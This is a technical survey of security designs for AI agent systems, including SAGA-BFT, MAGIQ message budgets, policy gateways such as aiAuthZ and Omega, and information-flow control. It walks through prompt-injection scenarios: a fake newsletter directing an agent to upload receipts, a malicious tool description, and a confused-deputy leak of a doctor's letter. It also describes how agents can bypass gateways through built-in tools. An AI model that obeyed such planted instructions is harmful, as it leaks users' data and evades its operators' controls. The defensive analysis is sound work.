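SAGA-BFT, one of the designs that Laws and colleagues propose, replaces Raft with a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol, which works even if some copies give false answers. The system has to be able to proceed when *f* of its *n* copies don't respond, and *f* of those that do respond may give false answers. The *n* − 2*f* correct answers outnumber the false ones only if *n* is greater than 3*f*. Tolerating one copy that gives false answers therefore takes four copies, while Raft needs three to tolerate one that crashes.

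The copies also have to exchange far more messages. Throughput fell to about 1% of ordinary SAGA's for the most common requests, and the overhead per contact rose from 0.323 s to 2.452 s. For the meeting task with GPT-5.4-mini, the higher overhead would be more than a fifth of the total time. These figures are for a system that protected only the database. The part of the Provider that applies contact policies would also need this protection, and would have to be custom-built.

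A hybrid design puts sensitive agents on a Byzantine-resistant group of servers and the rest on ordinary ones. When one group in ten was Byzantine-resistant, the average overhead was 0.632 s. Agents in the protected group wait longer than this average because they still use the slower protocol.

#### Auditing and monitoring

The cheaper designs try to catch a dishonest Provider instead of preventing its lies. In auditing, users set traps. An auditor registers two agents whose policies forbid contact, for example, and checks whether the Provider introduces them anyway. If the Provider misbehaves on a share *a* of requests, and each round contains *m* checks that would expose this, the chance of catching it in a round is

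*s* = 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵐ

and with δ seconds between rounds, detection takes δ / *s* seconds on average. In the experiment the Provider misbehaved 30% of the time and three checks ran every 15 seconds. That gives *s* = 0.657 and an average of about 23 seconds. If it misbehaved on one request in a thousand, the same audit would need about 83 minutes.

The formula assumes that the Provider cheats at random, and the simulated Provider attacked indiscriminately. A real attacker is more likely to have a specific target. A Provider that lied only about Tom's invoice agent would pass every check on the auditors' agents, even if it didn't know who the auditors were.

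Monitoring would catch that case. The cloud operator records the Provider's incoming requests and its replies, and compares them with the changes in the database. The monitor reconstructs each contact policy from these records and checks every decision against it. In tests, it detected all the injected attacks after a short delay. Throughput was about 95% of ordinary SAGA's, compared with 85% under auditing.

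Monitoring is the most practical of these designs, but it shifts trust to the cloud operator, who can read the decrypted traffic. Laws and colleagues cite insiders at cloud companies as one reason to worry about the Provider, so an organisation separate from the host should run the monitor. Monitoring also detects violations only after they happen, when a forbidden caller may already have succeeded. Neither Byzantine agreement nor auditing stops a Provider from leaking the data it holds.

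Tom's own copy of the contact policy would also help here, because his agent could turn away a caller that the Provider had falsely approved. Laws and colleagues point out that the caller would still have the agent's address and a one-time key, which it could try to use later under another identity.

#### Other registries

Some designs require less trust in the registry. In *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025), publishers can sign their records, and anyone can check a record's contents against its hash. Someone who breaks into the registry can't forge a signed record without the publisher's key. This works because the directory only helps agents find each other, and each client decides whose records to accept. SAGA's Provider also decides who may contact whom, and a correct signature on Tom's address doesn't show that the Provider applied his policy correctly.

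Signatures also need a starting point that everyone trusts. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026) describes a registry system in which a root authority approves the organisations that register agents. An attacker who takes over the root can issue records that look valid, and ordinary signature checks can't detect this because they rely on the root. The paper recommends requiring several parties to approve important changes, protecting keys, keeping audit logs and providing a way to revoke bad records. These measures reduce the risk, but Alice's company and the travel firm would still have to agree on whose root to trust.

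## Budgets on sessions and messages: MAGIQ

SAGA's contact policies cover only incoming contact, so they can't stop Alice's agent from approaching a stranger. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a later system that two of SAGA's designers worked on, can prevent this. It keeps SAGA's central Provider and its registration of agents by verified owners, but replaces SAGA's one-time keys and tokens with limits, most of them signed by the owner. Its cryptography is meant to withstand quantum computers.

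An owner sets four kinds of limit for each agent:

- **Contacts:** which agents it may approach, and which may approach it.
- **Sessions:** how many conversations it may have with each of them.
- **Messages:** how many messages it may send in a session.
- **Time:** how long it may stay active on a task.

A one-to-one session, or A-session, is a conversation between two agents. In a one-to-many session, or C-session, one agent coordinates several others and has a single budget for the whole task. A message here means a complete request or reply. A session can continue over several network connections, so an agent can't reset its message count by reconnecting.

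### Both owners have to permit the contact

Suppose Alice and Tom have these rules:

| Owner | Direction | Other agent | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | send | `tom@travel.example:invoices` | 10 |
| Tom | receive | `*@company.com:*` | 15 |

When Alice's agent asks to contact Tom's, the Provider looks for a matching rule on each side. It finds both and sets a counter to 10, the lower of the two budgets. It then signs a session token that names both agents, sends it to Alice's agent with the address and keys of Tom's agent, and lowers the counter to 9. When the counter reaches zero, the Provider refuses further sessions until an owner sets a new budget.

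Suppose the fake newsletter tells Alice's agent to send her receipts to an agent the attacker has registered. MAGIQ's Provider checks both Alice's list and the attacker's, finds no matching rule on Alice's, and refuses the connection.

A very broad rule for outgoing contact would undo this protection. The Provider also controls only introductions, so if the newsletter contains an ordinary network address, a hijacked agent can upload the receipts there without asking the Provider. Alice's company therefore still needs a filter on outgoing traffic.

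### How a hash chain counts messages

MAGIQ counts messages with a hash chain, a technique borrowed from a 1996 scheme for tiny internet payments. In *PayWord and MicroMint*, Rivest and Shamir wanted to let people pay one cent for a web page without creating a digital signature for every cent. On a typical workstation of the time, computing a hash was about 10,000 times faster than creating a signature.

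Suppose Alice allows her agent four messages to Tom's agent. Her agent starts with a secret value *s*₀ and applies a hash function H four times:

*s*ᵢ = H(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, session, Tom's agent)

This gives *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄. Anyone who has *s*₃ can compute *s*₄, but nobody can feasibly work back from *s*₄ to *s*₃. Alice's software signs *s*₄ together with the number 4, and her agent sends both to Tom's agent at the start. Each message then reveals the previous value in the chain:

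| Message | Value revealed | What Tom's agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *s*₃ | it hashes to *s*₄, which Alice signed |
| 2 | *s*₂ | it hashes to *s*₃ |
| 3 | *s*₁ | it hashes to *s*₂ |
| 4 | *s*₀ | it hashes to *s*₁ |
| 5 | none left | it refuses the message |

A fifth message would need a value that hashes to *s*₀, which Alice's agent doesn't have. It can't make a longer chain either, because Alice's software would have to sign the new end value. Each hash also includes the session and the name of the receiving agent, so Alice's agent can't use the same four values in another session or with another agent.

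The agent derives *s*₀ from the session and the two agents' names with a function that should need a secret key, but the formulas in Avizheh and colleagues' paper don't show one. The receiver repeats this calculation after the last message. If Tom's agent had the key from the start, it could work out the whole chain, so Alice's agent has to keep it secret until the end.

Tom's agent builds its own chain for its replies, and Tom's software signs it. The smaller of the two message budgets applies. Tom's software can refuse to sign the chain for a new session, so Tom can still block a caller that has already collected several session tokens.

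The agents also exchange time limits. If Alice allows ten minutes and Tom allows five, two honest agents stop after five. If Tom's agent is dishonest, Alice's agent still stops after ten.

Each agent relies on the other to enforce the message budget, so the guarantee holds only if at least one of them is honest. If a hijacked agent reaches another that colludes with it, the two can ignore the chains and exchange messages without limit.

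### Proof of who sent a message

The chain also helps identify the sender. Only Alice's agent knows *s*₃ before it sends the first message, and Alice's signature on *s*₄ ties the chain to her. Each message also has a tag, which the sender computes from the text and a secret key that the two agents share. Tom's agent can therefore tell that a message came from Alice's agent and that nobody changed it in transit.

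Avizheh and colleagues want outsiders to be able to verify this too. In their example, a malicious agent asks a harmless one to do part of the work of writing attack code, and the harmless agent has to prove where the request came from.

The protocol as described doesn't seem to provide that proof, because both agents hold the key for the tags and the revealed value doesn't depend on the text. Tom's agent could take *s*₂ from the second message, attach it to a request that Alice's agent never made, and compute a valid tag. An investigator could establish that Alice's agent had sent a second message, but not its wording.

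Rivest and Shamir acknowledged a similar weakness in their scheme, in which a payment doesn't specify what it is for, but their customers typically risked only a cent. Evidence of a crime has to meet a higher standard. To meet it, each agent could sign every message with its own key. MAGIQ requires this signature only for the message that opens a session.

### One budget for several agents

Suppose three hotels haven't sent their invoices, and Alice allows her agent twelve messages to get them. Her agent makes three chains of four values, each tied to one hotel's agent. With a single chain of twelve, no hotel's agent could tell which values Alice's agent had already used with the others.

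Alice's software combines the three end values in a Merkle tree, which hashes values in pairs until only one, the root, is left. The software then signs the root and the chain length once, instead of signing three times. Each hotel's agent receives the end value of its own chain and the few other hashes it needs to recompute the root. It can then enforce its limit of four messages without contacting the other hotels, and the total can't exceed twelve.

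This arrangement is rigid. If one hotel's agent needs a fifth message, Alice's agent can't use one left over from another hotel's budget. Alice's agent also needs a full list of its partners before it starts.

When the agent has to find its partners along the way, Alice's software creates a set of signing keys, each meant for one use, and gives them to the agent. The agent signs a new chain with the next key whenever it finds a partner. But a dishonest agent could use the same key with two partners, and neither would notice. Avizheh and colleagues assume "secure state management" to prevent this. Unless separate, protected software holds the keys, Alice would have to trust the agent she wants to limit not to reuse them.

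### What the security proof establishes

Avizheh and colleagues analyse MAGIQ in the Universal Composability framework, a standard method for proving that protocols are secure. They start by describing an imaginary trusted party that nobody can corrupt. It registers agents, checks both contact lists, delivers messages privately and ends a session when a budget runs out.

The proof compares this ideal world with one in which agents run the actual protocol. An observer chooses the tasks, sees the results and directs any corrupted agents. If no observer can tell the two worlds apart, an attacker can't achieve anything against the protocol that would be impossible against the referee. For example, the referee would never deliver a fifth message on a budget of four, so the protocol won't either. "Composability" means this guarantee still holds when many sessions and other protocols run at the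 same time.

The formal checks on SAGA didn't establish that the protocol enforces its owners' policies, so this proof goes further. It rests on these assumptions:

- Owners and the certificate authority are trustworthy, and secure hardware protects the owners' signing software.
- The Provider follows the protocol and stays available, although it may try to learn who talks to whom.
- Everyone has access to a trustworthy clock.
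- An attacker corrupts agents only before they contact others.
- The attacker can't break the cryptography.

The proof doesn't cover the case where a planted instruction reaches Alice's agent in the middle of a session. In practice this may have little effect on the budget, because if the attacker influences only the model, the ordinary code around it still reveals one value per message and stops after the fourth message.

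Laws and colleagues carried out 16 attacks on SAGA from inside its Provider, which makes MAGIQ's assumption about its own Provider harder to accept. A dishonest Provider in MAGIQ could ignore the contact lists and session budgets, because it applies them itself, but it couldn't raise a message budget, because the owners sign those.

The published proof is also incomplete. Avizheh and colleagues leave the detailed comparison of the two worlds to a longer version of the paper, along with the full proof for cases where the agent finds its partners during the task.

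### Resistance to quantum computers

SAGA uses elliptic-curve cryptography, so a powerful enough quantum computer could calculate Tom's private key from his public one and sign false records in his name. It could also decrypt conversations that an attacker recorded years earlier, so receipts sent today might need protection before such a computer exists.

NIST proposes to deprecate elliptic-curve, Diffie-Hellman and RSA cryptography after 2030 and disallow it after 2035, according to NIST slides by Regenscheid (2026). These dates come from *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, which the publication list on NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still describes as a draft, although Avizheh and colleagues present the dates as recommendations. However, a US executive order effectively makes 2030 a deadline for the government's most important systems, according to a June 2026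 update to the specialist blog post *NIST IR 8547* (2024).

Hash functions resist quantum computers much better, so MAGIQ uses them for its message counts and its owners' signatures. The signature scheme, XMSS, can produce only a fixed number of signatures per key, and the signer has to keep track of which ones it has used. The version in the tests allows 65,536, which is plenty for Alice. But a Provider that signed session tokens with the same version would use up a key in less than a minute at 100,000 introductions a minute, a rate that SAGA's Provider reached in tests.

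The proof also doesn't fully cover quantum attackers. It assumes that an attacker evaluates the hash function on one input at a time, but a quantum computer can evaluate it on many inputs in superposition. Cryptographers normally use a stronger model that allows for this.

### Costs compared with SAGA

Avizheh and colleagues measured computation on a workstation with a 16-core processor and averaged the results over 100 runs. The session figures below add up the work of everyone involved:

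| Cost | MAGIQ | SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's computation to register, once | 36.2 s | 2.3 ms |
| Owner's computation to register an agent, once | 36.0 s | 15.1 ms |
| Computation to set up a session | 17.3 ms | 6.5 ms |
| Computation per interaction | 0.06 ms | 1.7 ms |
| Data to set up a session | 88.65 KB | 2.12 KB |
| Data per request | 0.56 KB | 0.59 KB |

Registration is slow because XMSS prepares all of a key's signatures in advance. After registration, MAGIQ uses more computation than SAGA to start a session but much less for each interaction. By these figures, it uses less computation overall from the seventh interaction onwards.

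The amount of data is a bigger drawback. Setting up a session takes 89 KB, about 42 times as much as in SAGA, mostly because quantum-resistant keys and signatures are large. According to Regenscheid, a public key in ML-DSA-44, one of the new signature standards, takes 1,312 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve key. An office connection can easily handle one such setup, but the total adds up for an agent that starts thousands of short sessions. The contact lists and budgets would also work with ordinary signatures, so a company that doesn't yet need quantum resistance could use them with far less data.

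To estimate delays, Avizheh and colleagues used the same locations and quota as SAGA's task tests. MAGIQ added 0.176 s and SAGA added 0.165 s. With three newer models, MAGIQ accounted for 0.6% to 2.1% of the total time. The top of that range is slightly above the paper's claim of "well under 2%". Adding a third agent raised the delay to 0.336 s.

In these tests, each owner's signing software ran on the same device as the agent. If Alice's agent ran on a company server and her signing software on her phone, every new session would have to wait for the phone.

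The tests also measured only overhead. Syros and colleagues ran malicious agents against SAGA, but Avizheh and colleagues report no such test of MAGIQ, so software errors could still break guarantees that the design provides.

### A budget does not judge the message

Message limits stop a stranger from running up Alice's bill for model calls and keep two agents from replying to each other endlessly. They also give an attacker fewer attempts. Suppose each message has a 0.5% chance of hijacking the agent that reads it, the lowest success rate in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who can send four messages has about a 2% chance of hijacking the agent at least once, and one who can send 200 has about a 63% chance.

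MAGIQ counts messages without limiting their size or checking their contents. A hijacked agent could put a year of Alice's receipts into one message to a permitted partner. In the conversation Laws and colleagues reproduced, Mallory's agent got Bob's bank account number with one request, so even a budget of one message would not have protected him.

Alice can't solve this by choosing a smaller number, because her agent needs at least one message to ask for an invoice. MAGIQ's messages include the sender's stated intent, but the protocol doesn't compare that intent with the task or the data in the message. A request for an invoice and a request for a bank account number each use one value in the chain, and only a check that reads the message can distinguish them.

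## Checking each call at a gateway outside the agent

A gateway can apply rules to the contents of each call, whereas MAGIQ only counts messages. The agent sends the gateway a tool's name and arguments, such as a web address or the amount of a claim, and the gateway checks them against the policy. Unlike a network filter, the gateway doesn't have to decrypt traffic meant for someone else, because the agent addresses the call to it.

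### Why the check has to run outside the agent

Many agents have their own permission prompts, but an attacker who takes over the agent's program controls those too. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for.

An agent can bypass a gateway on a separate machine if it still has other tools that can do the same work. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes, the programs that carry out a model's tool calls, with their built-in shell, file and web tools still switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with a built-in tool and never contacted the gateway. aiAuthZ therefore includes a program that checks a runtime's settings and reports an error if it finds such tools alongside the gateway. A stronger precaution is to put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway.

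Running the check on the same machine as the agent can be risky. *Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, puts a proxy between the agent and its tool servers. In the simplest set-up, the proxy runs on a developer's computer and loads its rules from a file in the developer's home folder. The draft claims that the model cannot influence the proxy's decisions, but an agent that can edit files under the developer's account could rewrite the rules. The developer could prevent this by running the proxy and storing its rules under an account that the agent can't use.

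A check inside the agent's software can also work if an attacker influences only the model and the agent has no tool for running commands or editing its own files. Progent can run inside the agent's software. Kodathala didn't test aiAuthZ and Progent on the same attacks, so his results don't show how much security the separate machine adds.

### One call through aiAuthZ

Suppose Alice types "File last week's hotel expenses." Her software has a secret key *k* that it shares with the gateway, and it uses the key to compute a tag for the message:

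*tag* = HMAC(*k*, user, session, SHA-256(message), nonce, time)

The nonce is a random value that the software uses only once. The gateway checks that the time is within 300 seconds of its own clock, that the tag is correct and that it hasn't seen the nonce before. An attacker who copies the message therefore can't send it again. Alice's first verified message also ties the session to her, so the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session.

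The agent now reads the fake hotel newsletter and tries to send Alice's receipts to `https://collector.example/upload` with its web tool. Every tool call must include the ID of the latest verified message. The agent supplies the ID of Alice's request, and the gateway looks up her role and policy. The identity check can't stop this call because the agent really is working for Alice, even though it is following the newsletter's instructions.

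The gateway then applies three tests in order. Suppose the company has given Alice the role of "member" and lets members use the mail, finance and web tools:

| Gate | What it checks | Result for the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Role | whether members may use the web tool | passes |
| Arguments | whether the address is on the list of permitted URLs | refused, because the list is empty |
| Rate | whether the company's workspace has used up its quota for this tool | not reached |

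In aiAuthZ, an empty URL list permits no addresses. Alice's agent has the web tool but can't use it to contact any site until an administrator adds one to the list. This setting is part of the default policy, which also denies shell, file and email tools to anyone who isn't an owner.

The gateway records the refusal and its reason, and returns an error to the agent. Each record includes a hash that depends on the previous one:

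*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, record)

If someone edits record 40, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the links after it. Someone who controls the whole database could recalculate every hash, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system. The gateway can erase old message contents without breaking the chain, because the hashes cover only a digest of them.

By default, the aiAuthZ gateway only decides whether a call is permitted, and the agent's runtime enforces that decision and carries out permitted calls. A hijacked model can't change the decision, but an attacker who controls the runtime could ignore it. aiAuthZ can also forward permitted calls itself, which is safer if the agent has no other route to the services.

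Alice's signing key also needs to be stored where her agent cannot read it, or the agent could sign messages in her name. The gateway holds a copy of the key too, so its operator could forge a message from Alice. An outsider who distrusts the company would therefore not accept the records as proof.

### Where other designs put the policy

Four other systems divide the work differently:

| System | Where the policy check runs | What is signed | What the rules can cover |
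|---|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | a separate machine | the user's messages | role, arguments, number of calls |
| Open Agent Passport | a cloud service or local program, called from the agent's framework | the agent's permissions, by a registry | capabilities, amounts, recipients, domains |
| Agent Identity Protocol | a proxy in front of the tool servers | each call, by the agent | tools, arguments, sensitive data, human approval |
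| Authenticated Workflows | every tool, data source and model | each call, with the policy's ID, by the caller | the caller's rules and the receiver's |
| Omega | a protected part of a cloud machine | a report on the software and policy in use | destinations, functions, arguments, number of calls |

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a list of what an agent may do, signed by a registry. Alice's agent might have a passport that lets it file claims up to a daily total and contact two domains. A hook in the agent's framework pauses each tool call and requests a decision on whether to allow it. The agent can't raise its own limits without invalidating the signature. Uchibeke assumes that the framework is trustworthy, but an attacker who controls it can skip the hook, and then the signed limits have no effect.

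The passport belongs to the agent, not the person instructing it, so if Alice and a guest share an agent, both get the same rights. aiAuthZ can distinguish between them because each signs their own messages.

In Cao and Arango Gutierrez's draft, the agent signs its ID, the tool's name, a hash of the arguments, a nonce and the time. The proxy verifies the signature with a public key from a registry before it applies any rules. The signature identifies the agent that made a call and lets the proxy reject an agent whose owner has revoked it, though the revocation can take up to a minute to reach the proxy. A hijacked agent would still sign the upload to `collector.example`, and that signature would be valid.

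*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) puts a check at each tool, data source and model instead of using a single gateway. The receiver verifies the caller's signature, then allows the call only if both the caller's rules and its own permit it. A rule can also require a signed statement that an earlier step is complete. For example, the finance server could refuse to pay a claim until a receipt checker had signed a statement that the receipt was valid.

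These checks normally run as a library inside the program they protect. Rajagopalan and Rao assume that an attacker can't tamper with this library, which is a large assumption if the library shares a process with the agent. The assumption is much safer at the finance server, where the agent can't reach the library's code.

### Calls that wait for a person

aiAuthZ either allows a call or denies it. Cao and Arango Gutierrez add a third outcome, "hold", for calls that need human approval. The proxy keeps the call in a queue and sends the approvers the agent's name, the tool, the arguments and the rule that caused the hold. If nobody replies within five minutes, the proxy normally denies the call. An administrator can change the waiting time and can also set the proxy to allow a call when time runs out, which the draft recommends only for low-impact tools.

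This would suit Alice's claims over €500, but the draft's rules apply holds by tool, not by amount. The proxy can test the amount against a pattern, but it denies calls that fail the test rather than holding them. The company would have to hold every claim or have the finance server offer a separate tool for large ones.

The draft's sequence of steps also appears to contain a mistake. When a rule requires approval, the proxy skips the steps that check the arguments and scan them for sensitive data, and sends the call straight to the approval queue. If Alice approves, the proxy forwards the call without running those steps. The approval message is supposed to show the arguments with sensitive data removed, so the scan was probably meant to come first. A developer who followed the steps literally would give the riskiest calls fewer automatic checks than ordinary ones.

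The Open Agent Passport specification has a similar outcome called "escalate", but Uchibeke's software doesn't implement it yet. Companies that want human approval have to add it in their own applications.

### When the cloud host is not trusted

aiAuthZ's design fails if an attacker takes over the gateway's machine. A company that rents the machine also has to trust the cloud provider's staff and systems. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, address this problem with Omega, which runs agents and their policy engine in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory, so the cloud provider can't read or alter it. A graphics processor with similar protection runs the language model.

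Within the machine, Omega's design gives the agents the lowest privilege level and the policy engine a higher one. Agents have no direct network access, so they must send every request to a tool or another agent through the policy engine. A policy can limit how often an agent calls a function or require the user's permission. For example, it could permit one purchase and refuse a second that the agent attempts because of a planted instruction.

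Alice's company can verify the set-up through attestation, in which the hardware provides evidence of which software is running. Each result comes with a report covering the model, the agent's code, the policy and Alice's request, so the company can confirm that the provider hasn't replaced the policy with a weaker one. The report doesn't show whether the policy was sensible. Encrypting Omega's memory also doesn't protect receipts after they reach an outside service.

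### What the tests measured

All the test results for these systems come from their developers, and two of the systems have commercial backers. Uchibeke founded the company that develops and runs the Open Agent Passport software, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose software implements Authenticated Workflows. Cao and Arango Gutierrez's draft contains no test results.

#### aiAuthZ

Kodathala ran eight attack scenarios five times each on 15 models. He counted a scenario as a success for the attacker if the model made the dangerous call at least once. Claude Fable 5 refused every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash did worst, making the call in five of the eight scenarios. The gateway blocked every dangerous call.

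This follows almost directly from the set-up. Kodathala gave the caller a role without access to the tools the attacks needed, so any working gateway would have blocked them. He acknowledges this and argues that the useful finding is that protection no longer depends on the choice of model.

Another test isolates the effect of checking the user's identity. aiAuthZ blocked all nine attacks, while a version with the same kind of rules on arguments but no user identity blocked four. In the other five, an outsider used a tool that the owner was entitled to use. Without the user's identity, the gateway had to allow the tool for both or deny it to both. Kodathala wrote simplified versions of rival designs for this comparison, so the result doesn't measure how well the Open Agent Passport itself would have done.

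The test most like Alice's case used AgentDojo's simulated bank, with two models and 20 attack combinations. Neither model completed an attacker's task even without a defence, so the test could not show whether the gateway reduces successful attacks. The gateway still blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes. It relied on a list of known payees to block them, because the planted instructions led the agent to make the calls under the user's own identity.

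The same list blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, and task completion without attacks fell from 100% to 80% for both models. If that one payment explains the drop, the test had only five ordinary tasks, so it gives a very rough idea of how often the gateway would block real work.

#### Open Agent Passport

Uchibeke reports on a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. On the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost any transfer, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). On the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

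The comparison overstates how well the system works. On the hardest level, the passport gave the agent no capabilities and set the transfer limit at $0, so the agent couldn't have made a legitimate transfer either. The contest does show that persuading the model wasn't enough to get past the policy check. A better test would let the agent pay known suppliers and measure how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate payments the policy refuses.

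#### Authenticated Workflows and Omega

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system blocked every attack in 174 test cases and refused no legitimate operations. They produced the cases by repeating 18 attack variants across agent frameworks and settings, and they chose both the attacks and the policies. This is good evidence that the software works in several frameworks, but weaker evidence that a company's own policies would stop an attacker who could study them.

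Bodea and colleagues report that Omega's policies prevented a range of attacks in MCPSecBench, a benchmark for attacks on MCP. The tests didn't cover two of the design's main protections, because the prototype lacked the hardware separation between agents and policy engine and ran without the verified start-up process. Omega took on average 36% longer per step than ordinary containers, partly because protected graphics processors are slower, but it was 5% to 20% faster than giving each agent its own confidential machine.

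#### Delay per call

| System | Reported delay | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | up to 0.03 ms | the network trip to the gateway |
| Open Agent Passport, cloud service | 53 ms (median) | the network trip to the service |
| Open Agent Passport, local program | 174 ms (median) | nothing, since it needs no network |
| Authenticated Workflows | under 1 ms | optional checks by a language model, at 150 to 500 ms each |
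| Omega | about 0.01 ms to change privilege level and return | the policy check itself |

Model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, so even the slowest of these checks would add little to the total time. The local passport program is slower than the cloud service because it starts a separate Python process for each decision.

### When the gateway fails

If every call must pass through the gateway, an outage stops the agent. This is safe, but an administrator with a queue of unpaid claims may be tempted to let calls through unchecked. The Open Agent Passport denies calls by default when the authorisation service is unavailable. Operators can reverse this setting during development, and the audit log records that they did. Cao and Arango Gutierrez's proxy has a "monitor" mode that logs violations but still forwards the calls. This is useful for testing a new policy,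 but an administrator who forgets to switch it off leaves the agent unrestricted.

In Authenticated Workflows, a missing policy adds no restrictions. If someone deleted a finance server's rules by mistake, the caller's rules might be the only ones left. A company can reduce this risk with a restrictive base policy that applies to every agent.

Running several copies of a gateway makes outages less likely, but the copies have to share some information. Kodathala warns that copies of aiAuthZ need a shared list of used nonces. Otherwise, an attacker could capture one of Alice's messages and replay it to a copy that hadn't seen it.

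A crash can also leave a gap in the records. aiAuthZ writes its decision to the audit log before returning it, while the Open Agent Passport service returns the decision first and logs it afterwards. Cao and Arango Gutierrez log the call last, after the agent has received the tool's reply. If their proxy crashed just after forwarding a claim, the finance server could pay the claim even though the proxy had no record of the call. For anything that moves money, the gateway should write the record before allowing the call.

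### Documents and prompts from MCP servers

Besides tools, an MCP server can provide ready-made prompts and documents for the model to read, called resources. The finance server might publish the company's travel rules as a resource, and anyone able to edit that document could plant an instruction in it.

aiAuthZ's MCP interface handles the opening of a connection, the list of tools and tool calls. Cao and Arango Gutierrez likewise define their checks for tool calls. If an administrator lets the agent connect directly to the finance server to fetch its documents, neither gateway will see that traffic. The direct connection might also let the agent call tools without a check, so the finance server should refuse tool calls on it.

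Rajagopalan and Rao cover all three. They treat each resource as a tool with its own identity and a read-only policy, and require signatures on prompts. A signature doesn't make the content safe, because an employee could sign a prompt that quotes a malicious email.

Cao and Arango Gutierrez's proxy also scans tool replies before the agent reads them. It looks for patterns such as passwords and private keys, and can remove them or block the reply. The scan would probably miss an instruction to file a false claim, because the instruction may contain no such pattern.

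### Keeping credentials from the agent

With aiAuthZ's credential broker, the agent refers to a secret by name, and the gateway inserts the real value only after approving the call. If the agent bypasses the gateway with a built-in tool, it has no key to present to the finance server. The broker works only when the gateway forwards calls itself.

The gateway should also tie each key to one service, so that a hijacked agent can't have the finance key sent to another permitted site.

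In Cao and Arango Gutierrez's basic design, the agent still presents its own access token or API key to the tool server, so it could use the same credential without the proxy. In their version for larger organisations, the proxy can present a token on the agent's behalf after the checks succeed. Authenticated Workflows uses keys that expire with each session, which limits how long a stolen key works.

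### Traffic behind the gateway

Michael Schwartz objects that traffic behind a single gateway is still trusted. An attacker who breaks into a currency converter on the company's internal network could use it to send a false claim directly to the finance server. The request would bypass the gateway, and the finance server might accept it because it came from inside the network. Cao and Arango Gutierrez acknowledge that their proxy can't protect a tool server that accepts calls from other sources.

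The finance server could accept connections only from the gateway. That would block the converter's request, but the server would still rely entirely on the gateway to check requests, so anyone who took over the gateway could file whatever claims they liked.

A policy check inside the finance server removes this dependence. The server verifies who signed the call and applies its own rules, wherever the call came from. It also has information that the gateway may lack, such as whether Alice has already claimed for the same hotel stay. Rajagopalan and Rao argue that breaking one such check doesn't weaken the others, because each verifies calls independently.

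They still assume that a central key registry and policy store are trustworthy. An attacker who controlled those could mislead every check at once. The company also has to install and update the check in each service, which it can't do at the travel firm.

Alice's company would therefore do best to use both. A check inside the finance server would protect that server from any caller, while the gateway would control what her agent sends to outside services and keep their credentials away from the agent.

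## Misuse through permitted connections

A company that runs both a gateway and a check inside its finance server can refuse any call that breaks a rule. But in some attacks, the agent reads only what it may read and contacts only parties it may contact, and the harm comes from combining the two.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), an article about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory contained the billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved their debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

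Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler holding authority from both the system and the user, with no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. He proposed using a capability, a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. If users had to supply capabilities instead of file names, this user would have had none for the billing file.

Alice's agent is allowed to read her mail and to message a travel firm's invoice agent. A dishonest clerk at the firm can read what the invoice agent receives but has no access to Alice's mailbox. The clerk emails Alice a fake newsletter containing a hidden instruction for her agent to include the latest letter from her doctor in its next invoice request. If her agent complies, it sends the clerk the letter using only connections it is permitted to use.

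None of the earlier checks stops this. The travel firm's host is on the network allowlist, the token is valid, both owners permit the contact, and the letter fits into a single message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same problem with email. If an agent is allowed to send mail, injected text can get it to send private data in a plausible message.

Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here. His compiler received the file name as a separate input, so the system could require proof of permission with it. A tool call from Alice's agent doesn't show whether her request or the newsletter prompted it.

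### Instructions in a tool's description

Injected text can also reach the agent before it opens any mail. Tool servers supply a name, a description and a list of inputs for each tool, and the model uses these to decide which tool to call and how. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that a malicious description can influence the agent's plan before any tool has returned a result.

The dishonest owner of the currency converter at `rates.example` could claim in its description that the converter needs the traveller's recent correspondence to choose the right rate. The model might then copy Alice's letters into its request. Requiring a valid token doesn't prevent this, because Alice did let this agent call this converter, and the token establishes only that. The description could also tell the model to use another server's tool differently, for example by altering a claim it sends to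 the finance server. The altered claim would still come from the genuine agent with a genuine token.

A gateway can store each tool description that an administrator has reviewed and block the tool if its description changes. This protects against a server that replaces a harmless description with a harmful one after approval, but the administrator still has to recognise a description that is harmful when first reviewed.

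### Rules on where data may flow

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares access control to a gate, since it determines only whether the agent may use a resource. Information-flow control tracks the data afterwards. The system labels each piece of data by source when it arrives and applies the same labels to anything computed from it. Before sending a message, the system checks its label against the recipient and blocks the message if the label doesn't allow that recipient.

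CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, applies this method to agents. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If a step needs a fact from an email, a quarantined model with no tools reads the email and returns a value in a fixed format.
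4. The interpreter labels the value with its sources and permitted readers. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalises this label as a pair, (sources, readers).
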